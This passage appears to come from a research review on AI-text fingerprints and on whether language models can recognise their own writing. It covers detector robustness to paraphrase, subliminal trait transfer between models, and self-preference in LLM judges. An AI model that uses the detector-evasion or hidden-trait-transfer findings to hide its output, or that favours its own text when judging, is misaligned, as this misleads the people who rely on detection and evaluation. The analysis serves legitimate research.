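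Each assistant's text also has distinctive patterns. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 replies each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all from the same prompts. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o used words such as "certainly" and "overall" more often, while Claude more often referred back to the prompt with phrases such as "according to the text". The first token alone was enough for about 50% accuracy. In a second group of four smaller instruction-tuned models, accuracy fell only from 96% to 93% when the models were told to write briefly, and to 91% when they were told to write in plain text.

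The assistants still have much in common. When Sun and colleagues trained their classifier without Grok and then tested it on Grok's replies, it attributed 83% of them to ChatGPT. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that post-training itself moves assistants in a similar direction. They compared the probabilities that Llama 2's chat and base versions assign to a text. Even without the refinements of their final detector, the log ratio of these probabilities separated texts by GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from human ones with an average AUROC of 0.96. Meta's post-training had evidently made Llama 2 more likely to produce the kind of text that other companies' assistants would later write.

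Training data explains only part of a model's individual style. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models on the same data and could still tell their outputs apart when the models differed only in size, optimization settings or random seed. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) distinguished versions of a single base model that differed only in their LoRA adaptations, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of the original ones. Models of different sizes from the same family are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier correctly identified which of four Qwen2.5 models had produced a text 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

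### What survives paraphrasing

Sun and colleagues altered the texts in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy for the five assistants and 25% for the four base models.

| What the classifier received | Five assistants | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
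| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |

Word choice alone is usually enough to identify which assistant wrote a reply, since shuffling the words lowers accuracy only slightly. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after translation into Chinese, which removes nearly all the original words, so the signature doesn't depend on exact wording. The rest of it is in the reply's content, such as which points it makes, in what order and in how much detail. Even a summary preserves some of that content.

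These figures measure how much information is left after rewriting. That is a more generous test than checking whether an existing detector would still work, because the classifiers were trained on thousands of texts rewritten the same way. Someone reading a single paraphrased essay usually doesn't know which program rewrote it, and the paraphraser adds patterns of its own.

Signatures that depend on exact tokens are far more fragile. When Wu and colleagues replaced 1% of the tokens in AI texts at random, Binoculars' score on GPT-4 Turbo's texts fell from between 0.94 and 0.98 to 0.87. A random token can easily have a surprisal of 10 nats, so replacing one token in a hundred raises the average surprisal by about 0.1 nats per token, which makes the text look more human. A full paraphrase replaces most of the tokens with another model's choices, so it should destroy most evidence of the original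 temperature or truncation, along with the close fit to the first model's probabilities.

### Is base-model text harder to detect?

Commercial detectors are much worse at detecting text from base models than text from assistants. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram often classified base-model text as overwhelmingly human, but not text from the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, GPTZero relies on perplexity, while Pangram is a trained classifier that doesn't use it. McGovern and colleagues had already found in 2024 that chat models were easier to detect than standard language models.

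Pangram, which sells the detector of the same name, offers an explanation that fits these results. It says that training gives assistants preferences and that "it's very hard to prevent them from surfacing". A base model has had no such training. Pangram also argues, in an essay on its website, that a base model's range is wide enough to approximate almost any author, and that training on human ratings narrows that range towards whatever scores well. The company has a commercial interest in the idea that text from every assistant is detectable. However, the independent evidence on instruction tuning also supports its explanation, and a detector company gains nothing by admitting that its detector misses text from base models.

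Likelihood-based detectors fail on plainly sampled text from base models. Kempton and colleagues tested three of these detectors on such text from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, using a different model for scoring. Across models and types of text, AUROC ranged from 0.33 to 0.49 for Binoculars and from 0.20 to 0.38 for Fast-DetectGPT. When sampling was limited to the 50 most likely tokens, the ranges were 0.75 to 0.95 and 0.61 to 0.92.

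Scores below 0.5 mean that the sampled text was less predictable to the scoring model than the human text. When model B scores text sampled from model A, the average surprisal is the cross-entropy, H(A) + KL(A‖B), which exceeds A's entropy whenever the two models' predictions differ. Pretraining reduced B's surprisal on human text but not on A's mistakes, so B tends to assign low probability to words that A wrongly rates as plausible. Truncation removes most of these words, and post-training makes them rarer.

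Base-model text does have a signature, though. Dubois and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on plainly sampled text from a base model, and it reached 96% accuracy on such text. That figure is hard to interpret because the classifier had trouble with unfamiliar news articles. Sun and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it used no human text, and their classifier identified the right base model 87% of the time. If a commercial classifier misses the signature, the reason may be that it was trained on little base-model text. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) lists the 26 models that generated a sample of texts like those Pangram trains on, and at least 19 are commercial assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

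A base model doesn't write in a chatbot style, so it would have to rely on subtler differences to tell its own text from human writing.

### How signatures spread through training

A model that trains on another model's text picks up its signature. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on replies from Llama and another on replies from Gemma, Google's open model. A classifier could tell the two copies' replies apart 98.9% of the time. When they trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at distinguishing the two models fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

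Training on sampled text can even build a sampling setting into a model's own probabilities. Kempton and colleagues trained small base models on replies written by people, by Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, or by Llama 3.1 8B at 0.7. They then sampled from the new models without any adjustment. Only the models trained on the 0.7 replies overused likely words, as measured with a separate scoring model.

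*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, describes a case where, unlike in these examples, the passed-on trait isn't visible in the text. The researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training and about 60% of the time afterwards. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models.

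A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose weights have changed by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some input respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that direction and the teacher's change is

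Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. Learning to imitate the teacher on any input, including lists of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it was. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The calculation behind subliminal learning doesn't involve recognizing text from related models, though subliminal learning is sometimes taken as a sign that models can do this. The student's weights change because training pushes its outputs towards the teacher's, and this doesn't require the student to recognize which model wrote the numbers. When Cloud, Le and colleagues put the number sequences into a model's prompt instead of training on them, the preference for owls did not carry over.

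## Can a model pick out its own text from human text when asked?

The simplest experiment is to show a model a text and ask whether the model wrote it. In 2024, several chat models could do this better than chance when the alternative was human text, but they made many mistakes and usually did worse when the alternative came from another chat model. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the scores are out of date, but the experiments still give some idea of how a model arrives at a correct answer.

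### News summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small chat version of Llama 2. (Arjun Panickssery is not the Nina Panickssery who worked with Ackerman.) The models summarized news articles that already had human summaries, which were single sentences for BBC articles and three or four short highlights for CNN and Daily Mail articles. The models wrote at temperature zero, always taking the most likely token, so their summaries were probably more predictable than their everyday output. The researchers matched the punctuation and capitalization of the human summaries and removed bullet points, but other differences remained. For example, many of the human highlights read like clipped headlines.

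In the pairwise test, the model saw an article and two summaries, and answered "1" or "2" to say which summary it had written. The score is the share of probability the model gave to the correct number, averaged over both orders of the summaries. GPT-4 averaged 0.67 on BBC articles and 0.75 on CNN articles, while the other two models scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The paper's headline figure is 73.5% accuracy for GPT-4.

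Asking in both orders matters because the models favored one position. On the CNN articles, Llama 2 gave the same number in both orders almost every time, so its answers did not depend on the summaries. GPT-4 did this for 31% of BBC pairs and 38% of CNN pairs. When GPT-4 chose the same summary in both orders, it was right 78% of the time on BBC articles and 96% on CNN articles.

All of these figures pool human summaries with summaries by other models. The paper's individual test separates them. Here the model saw one summary and answered "yes" or "no" to whether it had written it. The researchers then compared its answers on two summaries of the same article:

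score = P(yes | own) / [P(yes | own) + P(yes | other)]

A score of 0.5 means the model was equally willing to claim both.

| Model tested | Articles | Against human | Against GPT-4 | Against GPT-3.5 | Against Llama 2 | Against Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | BBC | 0.71 | – | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | CNN | 0.72 | – | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | BBC | 0.58 | 0.50 | – | 0.51 | 0.51 |
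| GPT-3.5 | CNN | 0.52 | 0.49 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 | BBC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 | CNN | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries most easily from human ones, and GPT-3.5 could hardly distinguish its own from any others. The pairwise test showed the same order. All three models were best at telling their own text from human text, the only kind Llama 2 could distinguish from its own.

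A model can score well in the individual test without answering correctly. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.04 for its own summary and 0.016 for a human one, it scores 0.71, even though it would almost always answer "no" to both. GPT-4's average probability of "yes" was similarly low, below 0.2 for every source including itself, so it would have answered "no" for most of its own summaries. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 leaned toward "yes", with averages above 0.7 for every source.

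The results also depended on the task. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which models had to recognize ten-sentence fables they had written. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, which was right less than half the time.

### Training a model to recognize its text

GPT-3.5 improved a great deal after the researchers fine-tuned it on pairs of summaries for 500 articles, with the correct answer supplied. When they tested it on 500 other articles, its pairwise score rose from 0.54 to 0.90 on BBC articles and from 0.48 to 0.96 on CNN articles. When it was trained on one collection and tested on the other, it still scored about 0.75, so some of what it learned applied to both kinds of summary.

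The paper's summary reports over 90% accuracy for Llama 2 as well, but its detailed scores don't support this. After 500 examples, Llama 2's scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.79. One of the Llama 2 control models, trained to always answer "1", supposedly scored 0.95 on CNN articles. But the paper also reports that this model gave the same number in both orders for 98% of the pairs. A model can't average above 0.75 on such pairs, so the Llama 2 figures are unreliable.

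GPT-3.5's improvement after fine-tuning confirms that its summaries have distinctive features and that a language model can learn them from labeled examples. RoBERTa, the small classifier that researchers trained to detect other models' text, learns in the same way, even though it didn't write any of that text. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about how well GPT-3.5 could recognize its own writing before fine-tuning.

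Panickssery and colleagues ran this training mainly to test whether recognition causes self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own text when judging. As GPT-3.5's recognition score on CNN articles rose from 0.48 to 0.96, its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.43 to 0.97. The relationship between the two scores was nearly linear across the fine-tuned models.

The researchers also trained control models on unrelated questions, such as which summary had more vowels. These models' scores fell on the same line, which the researchers take as support for the link. But the vowel-counting version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.18 on recognition and 0.17 on preference, as if it were still counting vowels in both tests. Both questions ask for a "1" or a "2" in similar wording, so fine-tuning may change a model's answers to both in the same way.

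A test in a different format is more convincing. When GPT-3.5 rated BBC summaries one at a time from 1 to 5, its preference for its own summaries over human ones rose from 0.53 to 0.75 after recognition training. Training on readability raised it to 0.62, and the other control tasks had less effect. Recognition training therefore probably adds to self-preference, although Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that correlation doesn't prove causation.

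### Continuing a human text

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) used a harder task than recognizing summaries in their Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of models' knowledge about themselves and their circumstances. A model receives the opening of a human text, from a source such as Reddit or the EU's AI Act, and writes a plausible continuation. It later has to tell its own continuation from the original. Its usual style should be less obvious than in a summary because it is imitating someone else's text.

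Both versions of the test begin with a pair of continuations labeled "Entity 1" and "Entity 2". In the "who" version, the model must identify which entity it is. In the "groups" version, it gets a new pair of texts and must match each one to an entity. Only the "who" version requires the model to recognize its own text, because it could pass the "groups" version by matching texts on style alone.

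*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that some of the models Laine and colleagues tested did clearly better than chance. According to Ackerman and Panickssery, the models that succeeded were among the larger ones, and the small Llama 2 chat model failed.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) tested 18 newer models on both versions of the task, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models continued openings of 128 characters, and guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50% on every ability in the benchmark, including self-recognition.

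For most of these abilities, the average model covered between 22% and 46% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. Two abilities other than self-recognition went higher, so the average self-recognition score was probably no more than about 50 + 0.46 × 50 = 73%. All three people in a pilot study got every self-recognition question right. Li and colleagues then dropped the task from the main human study as too easy and recorded the human score as 100%. Three people are too few to establish a human baseline, but the result suggests that the models had much room to improve.

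The newer results cover far more capable models than those of 2024, including several that reason before answering, but the average model probably still got at least a quarter of the questions wrong. The combined score doesn't show whether models had more trouble telling the texts apart or working out which author they were. The newest models in the comparison came out in August 2025, so the scores don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

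### Chat and base versions of Llama 3

Ackerman and Panickssery studied one small model, Llama3-8b-Instruct, in much more detail. They used news summaries of both kinds, answers based on Wikipedia articles, and continuations from the Situational Awareness Dataset, with at least 1,000 texts of each type. They also tested the model's base version.

In the pairwise test, the chat model succeeded on all four collections, partly because its texts were usually longer than the human ones. Trimming all texts to the same length lowered its accuracy on most collections. Its accuracy rose on the Wikipedia answers because the human texts there had been longer, which had misled the model.

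The base model also used length, but it tended to attribute the longer text to someone else, even though its own news summaries were longer than the human ones. The difference in length was therefore not enough for it to identify its own text. For this reason, Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model's use of length could be genuine knowledge of how it writes, and not simply a flaw in the test.

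In the individual test, the model receives one text at a time, so it cannot compare two side by side. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to "yes" after its own text than after the corresponding human text. In the first two columns of results, the model also received the source article or opening and the instructions to the writer.

| Type of text | Chat model, with context | Base model, with context | Chat model, text alone |
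|---|---|---|---|
| CNN highlights | 57.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| BBC one-sentence summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| Answers from Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% | 65.6% |
| Answers to Quora questions | – | – | 62.3% |

With context, the chat model did better than chance on every type of text except the Wikipedia answers. The base model never beat chance. The chat model did best on continuations of about 400 tokens, and it did equally well on them without context. On BBC summaries of 20 to 30 words, it did modestly better than chance with the article as context, but significantly worse than chance without it. A summary that short may carry too little stylistic evidence, whereas the article lets the model consider which facts it would have picked.

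### Why perplexity doesn't explain the answers

Always choosing the continuation with the lower perplexity would have been right for 99% of the pairs. The chat model's own continuations had a median perplexity 0.11 times that of the human ones, a difference of about 2.2 nats per token in average surprisal.

The correlation between the perplexity ratio and the model's answers was −0.04 for these pairs, and between −0.01 and 0.06 for the other three collections. These low correlations are strong evidence that Llama3-8b-Instruct didn't simply follow perplexity. They could also occur if the model considered only which text had the lower perplexity and ignored the size of the gap, but then it would have been right almost every time on the continuations, and it was not.

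The model had the probabilities it needed for this check, but it either didn't combine them into a measure of fit or didn't connect the result to the question of who wrote the text. People asked about their own writing probably don't count word frequencies either, and may go by whether it sounds like them. Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat model relies on similar knowledge of its own style.

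### An internal direction for "I wrote this"

To find out how the chat model reaches its answer, the researchers looked for a direction, or fixed pattern of changes, in its activations. They took 290 pairs of texts for which the model had correctly claimed its own text and disclaimed the human one. They averaged the activations for each kind of text and subtracted the human-text average from the own-text average. They also removed the parts that reflected only the wording of the answer, such as "A" versus "B" or "I" versus "he".

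Adding the resulting direction while the model answered made it claim to have written every text, and subtracting the direction made it deny having written any of them. These effects were strongest at layers 14 to 16, about halfway through the network. On an unrelated task with yes-or-no answers, adding the direction at layer 16 had no effect, so it doesn't simply make the model more likely to say yes. Subtracting it had a modest effect on that task, which suggests some overlap with negation in general.

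Steering shows that a direction can control the model's answer, but not that the model normally uses it. To test this, the researchers removed the direction from the activations. The chat model then claimed authorship of under 30% of texts, down from about 50%, while the base model's answers and results on the unrelated tasks didn't change. The chat model evidently relies partly on this direction when it claims to have written a text.

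In another experiment, the researchers added the direction only at the tokens of the text the model was judging. This also made the model more likely to claim the text as its own, even in the pairwise test, where the answer is just a number. Removing the direction from those tokens had a much smaller effect. The model became less sure of the correct answer in only 53% to 58% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from an intervention with no effect. So the model mostly recognizes the features of its own text in other ways, and this direction matters more for turning that recognition into a claim of authorship.

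Adding the direction also made the model claim to have written a news report about election lawsuits, which it had attributed to a journalist without steering. The effect extended beyond authorship. Adding the direction made the model agree that it was Optimus Prime, which the question described as a humanoid robot, and subtracting it made the model deny being Meta's language model. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the direction is related to the model's concept of "self". Cheerful, conversational texts activated it most, and rude or highly technical texts activated it least. Post-training encourages the first kind of writing and discourages much of the second.

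The base model shared part of this mechanism. In both models, the model's own text activated the direction in early layers, even without a question. The activation correlated with the answer only in the chat model, where a weak link appeared around layers 14 to 16. On the continuations, the correlation between the direction's average activation and the probability that the model claimed its own text was 0.11. The base model therefore registered features typical of its own text but didn't use them when asked about authorship.

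### Is exposure in post-training the reason?

Ackerman and Panickssery think that the chat model learned its own style from exposure to its output during post-training. Their evidence is that the base model, which had no such exposure, failed, and that perplexity doesn't explain the chat model's success. This evidence is indirect, because post-training changes several things at once.

One of those changes is that the model learns whom "you" refers to. A base model can continue text in anyone's voice, so it isn't obvious whom the question "Did you write this?" addresses. Post-training teaches the model that "you" means an AI assistant and that assistants write in a certain way. A model that has learned this could claim to have written every helpful, upbeat text, even if it never trained on its own replies. The early activation in the base model fits this alternative explanation well, because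 the base model already responded to the relevant features and lacked only the link from them to an answer.

Two findings from the first section are also evidence against a precise memory of the model's own style. Llama 3 had trouble telling its own texts from other chat models' texts of equal length, and a larger Llama model readily claimed its base model's summaries as its own.

Entropy measurements offer some support for exposure. G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write and read text in various personas, and measured the entropy of its predictions. Entropy was lowest for text in the default assistant persona. It was slightly higher when the model both wrote and read as another character, such as a pirate, and higher still when the writing and reading personas differed. G. and Lindsey suggest that a text's likelihood under the model and the familiarity of such text from training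 both matter. But training makes the assistant's style familiar no matter which model wrote the examples, so this result fits both explanations.

Olmo 3 Think would allow a more direct test, because it trains on its own text only in the last stage, reinforcement learning. If exposure to its own text is essential, the model should recognize its writing poorly until that stage and then improve. If it already does well after supervised fine-tuning, the explanation fails for this model. Researchers could also give a base model a few labeled examples of its own text in the prompt. If it then recognized new examples, its earlier failures came from lacking a connection between "you" and a style, not from lacking training on its own output.

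### What a correct answer shows

Newer models appear good at telling AI text from human text in general. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) concludes that they can identify an author as human or AI from a single text.

Suppose a model labels 95% of all AI-written texts and 5% of human texts as its own. Its balanced accuracy is 95% when the test mixes its own texts with human ones. If another assistant's replies replace the human texts, the model labels 95% of those as its own too, and its balanced accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing, although the model hasn't changed. GPT-4's lower scores against other models and Llama 3's failures on trimmed texts are less extreme versions of the same effect.

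Detecting AI text isn't quite enough to explain every correct answer, because the model must also connect such text with the word "you", which the Llama 3 base model failed to do. A chat model that says it wrote a text has therefore judged that the text looks machine-made or resembles writing familiar from training, and that an assistant like itself could have written it. To recognize the text as its own, it would also have to rule out other assistants, and researchers disagree about whether models can do this. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that ten models rarely beat chance at telling their own text from other models', and *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) suggests that models simply pick the answer they consider best.

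## Do models recognise themselves, or go by quality, length and style?

When a model has to tell its own text from another assistant's, spotting machine writing no longer helps. Several studies find that models instead pick the text that seems better, longer or more carefully documented, and call it their own. This shortcut can give a strong or wordy model a high score and a weak or terse one a score well below chance.

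### Claiming the best answer

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, ten models wrote "security questions" meant to elicit answers that would show which model had given them. One question asked for a description of any entity with three special powers, and another asked how many times the letter "e" appears in a sentence. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers discarded answers that named a model or its developer. Each model then saw a question with two, three or five answers and had to pick its own.

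When asked which of two answers was its own, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude 3 Opus's only 30% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-3.5 did tell the answers apart but usually picked the wrong one. In general, weaker models picked stronger models' answers as their own, and the ranking this implied resembled public leaderboards, with GPT-4 as the clear exception.

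When the researchers asked models which answer they preferred, rather than which they had written, the overall pattern stayed the same. They also paired answers to two different questions and hid the questions, which makes quality hard to compare but preserves each model's style. Many models' choices then moved towards 50%. This is more consistent with models judging quality than with models recognising their own style, although style is also harder to compare between unrelated texts.

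The paper suggests that this tendency comes from post-training, which rewards a model for producing text that raters prefer. The model may come to treat any good answer as the kind it writes. A weak model can often judge an answer better than it can write one, so it would identify answers as its own that it could never have produced. If different developers' raters have similar preferences, the developers' models would also agree on which answers are best.

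Some answers contained more specific clues, as Llama 3 70B often opened by complimenting the user and Claude 3 Opus often declined a request before answering it. With answers limited to 100 words, Claude 3 Opus picked its own 82% of the time when they had such a preamble, and 62% when they had neither a preamble nor a refusal. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 80% and 67%. The scores on plain answers may show some recognition, but both models were among the stronger ones in the test, so choosing the better answer would also have led them to pick their own.

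### How much does quality explain?

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) measured the shortcut on a larger scale, in 21 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models replied to 250 prompts in four areas: summaries of how-to articles, everyday requests, questions on sensitive topics, and programming. They then judged replies in pairs or one at a time, shown either in a user's message or as the assistant's own turns. For replies in a user's message, the researchers also asked the models about quality, in almost the same words as the recognition question.

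When replies were shown in pairs, models that recognized their own more often also preferred them more often. The R² between the two rates, the share of variation in one that a straight-line fit to the other explains, was between 0.61 and 0.89 in the four areas. When replies were shown singly, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. Part of that drop occurs because scores on single replies are close to 50%, which leaves little variation to predict.

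The rival's strength mattered as well. St. Amand and colleagues took each model's Elo score from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' replies. By the usual Elo formula, a model that leads by D points wins a vote with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 100-point lead in Arena rating corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%, which is 14 percentage points above chance. In pairs inside a user's message, recognition accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points of lead. A model that could not recognise its own style and picked the reply an Arena voter would pick should show almost the same slope. The match may be partly coincidence, since Arena's voters judged replies to other prompts.

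The fitted line also gives the accuracy to expect against a rival of equal Elo, where this shortcut shouldn't help. These are the estimates for some of the models when the replies were in a user's message:

| Model | Pairs | Single replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.5% | 49.9% |
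| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| Average of all 23 configurations | 59.9% | 54.0% |

St. Amand and colleagues counted a model with and without its reasoning mode as two configurations. In paired comparisons, 21 of the 23 configurations scored above 50%, and for 17 of those the whole 95% interval was above 50%. The researchers conclude that quality explains only part of recognition.

That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because Elo measures what people like. A model that rates its own style slightly higher than people do would pick its own text over an equally rated model's without recognising it. Such a preference could explain the high scores of Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on pairs, which nearly vanish on single replies. Claude Opus 4.1 is a better candidate for real recognition, since it stayed above 60% in both formats.

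Stronger models seemed to recognize their own text better, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.80 between Elo and pairwise accuracy. Among rivals within 20 Elo points of each other, the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.27. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from having weaker rivals. However, the restricted comparison is imperfect because it contains more pairs of models from the same developer, which may write alike.

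### Training a model to claim a style

Fine-tuning can make the claims more accurate. St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 100 examples, half of them the model's own text and half another model's. Training in one format usually improved accuracy in others, but the gains varied widely. When Qwen 3.0 30B trained on the other three formats, its accuracy on pairs in a user's message rose by an average of 56 percentage points, while GPT-OSS 20B's rose by only two. Training on one subject also improved average accuracy on others, though Qwen's accuracy on sensitive questions fell by 28 points.

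The training also affected how the models judged text. They ranked replies to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. After training to recognize its own text in pairs, GPT-OSS 20B ranked that text 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own text lower than before in five of seven training conditions.

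St. Amand and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own. As a judge, it then ranked Qwen's text 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to claim the text of the larger GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that text 0.33 places higher. The researchers take this as evidence that a model prefers text it believes it wrote. A simpler explanation is that training taught each model to choose a certain style in any comparison, whatever the question. Under either explanation, a model can learn to claim another model's style as readily as its own.

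### Longer and better documented code

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) looked for the same shortcuts in program code, where style is easier to measure. Five models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each wrote solutions to 257 short Python problems. Each model then saw its own solution next to another model's and had to pick its own. The researchers compared the results with those of simple rules, such as always choosing the longer solution.

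Models' accuracy at identifying their own solutions ranged from 29% to 84% across 14 pairings, and correlated at r = 0.93 with how often their own solution was longer. GPT-5 scored 82% against Grok, but always choosing the longer solution scored 97.5% on the same pairs. GPT-5's solutions averaged 18 lines, and all had a docstring (a description at the start of a function). Grok's averaged seven lines, and only 17% had one. Claude Haiku scored 84% against DeepSeek and 32% against GPT-5, so its score depended mostly on which model it was compared with.

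Relying on length can still be a kind of self-knowledge. If GPT-5 has learned that it writes long, documented functions, those features are good evidence that a function is its own. But DeepSeek wrote some of the shortest solutions and still claimed the longer one about two thirds of the time, scoring between 29% and 31% against its three rivals. All the models except GPT-5 seemed to claim the longer, better documented solution whether or not they wrote that way themselves.

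To test how much depended on such features, Barkhordar and Thapa removed docstrings, comments and type hints (notes on the kind of data a function handles), and gave local variables neutral names. The programs passed the same number of tests as before. In ten of the 12 repeated comparisons, accuracy was between 44% and 58%, not clearly different from guessing. The other two results followed the remaining differences in length. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok dropped from 82% to 45%, even though choosing the longer solution would still have been right 85% of the time, so GPT-5 had evidently been relying on the documentation.

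A simple trained classifier was still right 93% to 96% of the time when distinguishing GPT-5's stripped code from each rival's, and 58% to 83% of the time for other pairs of models. The stripped code still contained information about its author that the language models didn't use. The comparison favors the classifier, because it had labeled examples of both authors' code and the language models had none. Code with variables named v0 and v1 also looks unlike what any model normally writes. The samples were small enough that effects of up to 14 percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

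The same features explained the one clear case of self-preference. Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's in 75% of pairs, while Gemini chose Haiku's in 63% of the same pairs. When the code was stripped, the rates were 48% and 49%. Haiku also favored documented solutions when neither solution was its own. A model can therefore favor its own work because it favors certain features, without recognizing the work as its own.

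### A flattering score for always saying no

Barkhordar and Thapa also showed the models one solution at a time and asked whether they had written it. Only a third of the solutions were the model's own, so a model that always answered "no" would have a raw accuracy of 66.7% without recognizing any of its own code. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the model's own solutions (here 0%) and on the rest (100%), which gives 50%, the same as guessing.

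Some of the real results were similar:

| Model and problems | Says "yes" to own code | Says "yes" to others' code | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0% | 0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, short problems | 0% | 2% | 65.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, function completion | 88% | 87% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, data science | 89% | 72% | 48.0% | 58.2% |

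Balanced accuracy stayed between 49% and 58% across all 15 combinations of model and problem set. Grok had the highest, yet its raw accuracy was far below Haiku's. GPT-5 never claimed a solution as its own in 1,668 attempts, and sometimes replied that it couldn't know.

The imbalance was greater in *Know Thyself?*, where each of ten models wrote a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would score 90%. The models averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. The paper treats scores below 90% as failures, which is too strict. A model that answered "yes" for 80% of its own texts and 20% of the others would have a real ability to recognise its own writing but would score only 80%.

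The paper also reports F1, which combines the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it claims. Every model scored below 30%. The hypothetical model above would have scored 44%, so the results rule out an ability that strong. But the yes-or-no results are compatible with a moderate ability, because a model that claimed 60% of its own texts and 30% of the others would have an F1 of only 28%, with a balanced accuracy of 65%.

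### Putting a name to a style

A second test in *Know Thyself?* gave the models a list of all ten models and asked which one had written each text. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the 500-word texts but received 97.7% of the guesses. In their written reasoning, models often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier and credited them with the good writing. GPT-5 read a text by Gemini and attributed the phrase "not merely X but Y" to Claude, although Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model.

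Some of these mistakes came from models getting their own names wrong, not from style. GPT-5 dismissed its own name as fake, reasoning that no such model had been released yet. GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, called itself Claude in half of its answers to "Who are you?". A model that has its own name wrong can't pick the right one from a list, even if the text seems familiar.

A model that has wrongly learned what another model's output looks like can score far below chance at identifying it. Barkhordar and Thapa showed GPT-5.3-Codex two solutions, told it that one was by Claude Opus 4.6 and the other by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked which was Opus's. It was right 7.8% of the time. It nearly always chose the solution with a docstring, though only seven of Opus's 257 solutions had one. It may have been relying on Claude Haiku's style, since 98% of Haiku's solutions have docstrings, or it may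 have credited Opus with the more polished code. It could clearly tell the two styles apart, but averaging this result with successes elsewhere would make the judges look as if they were guessing.

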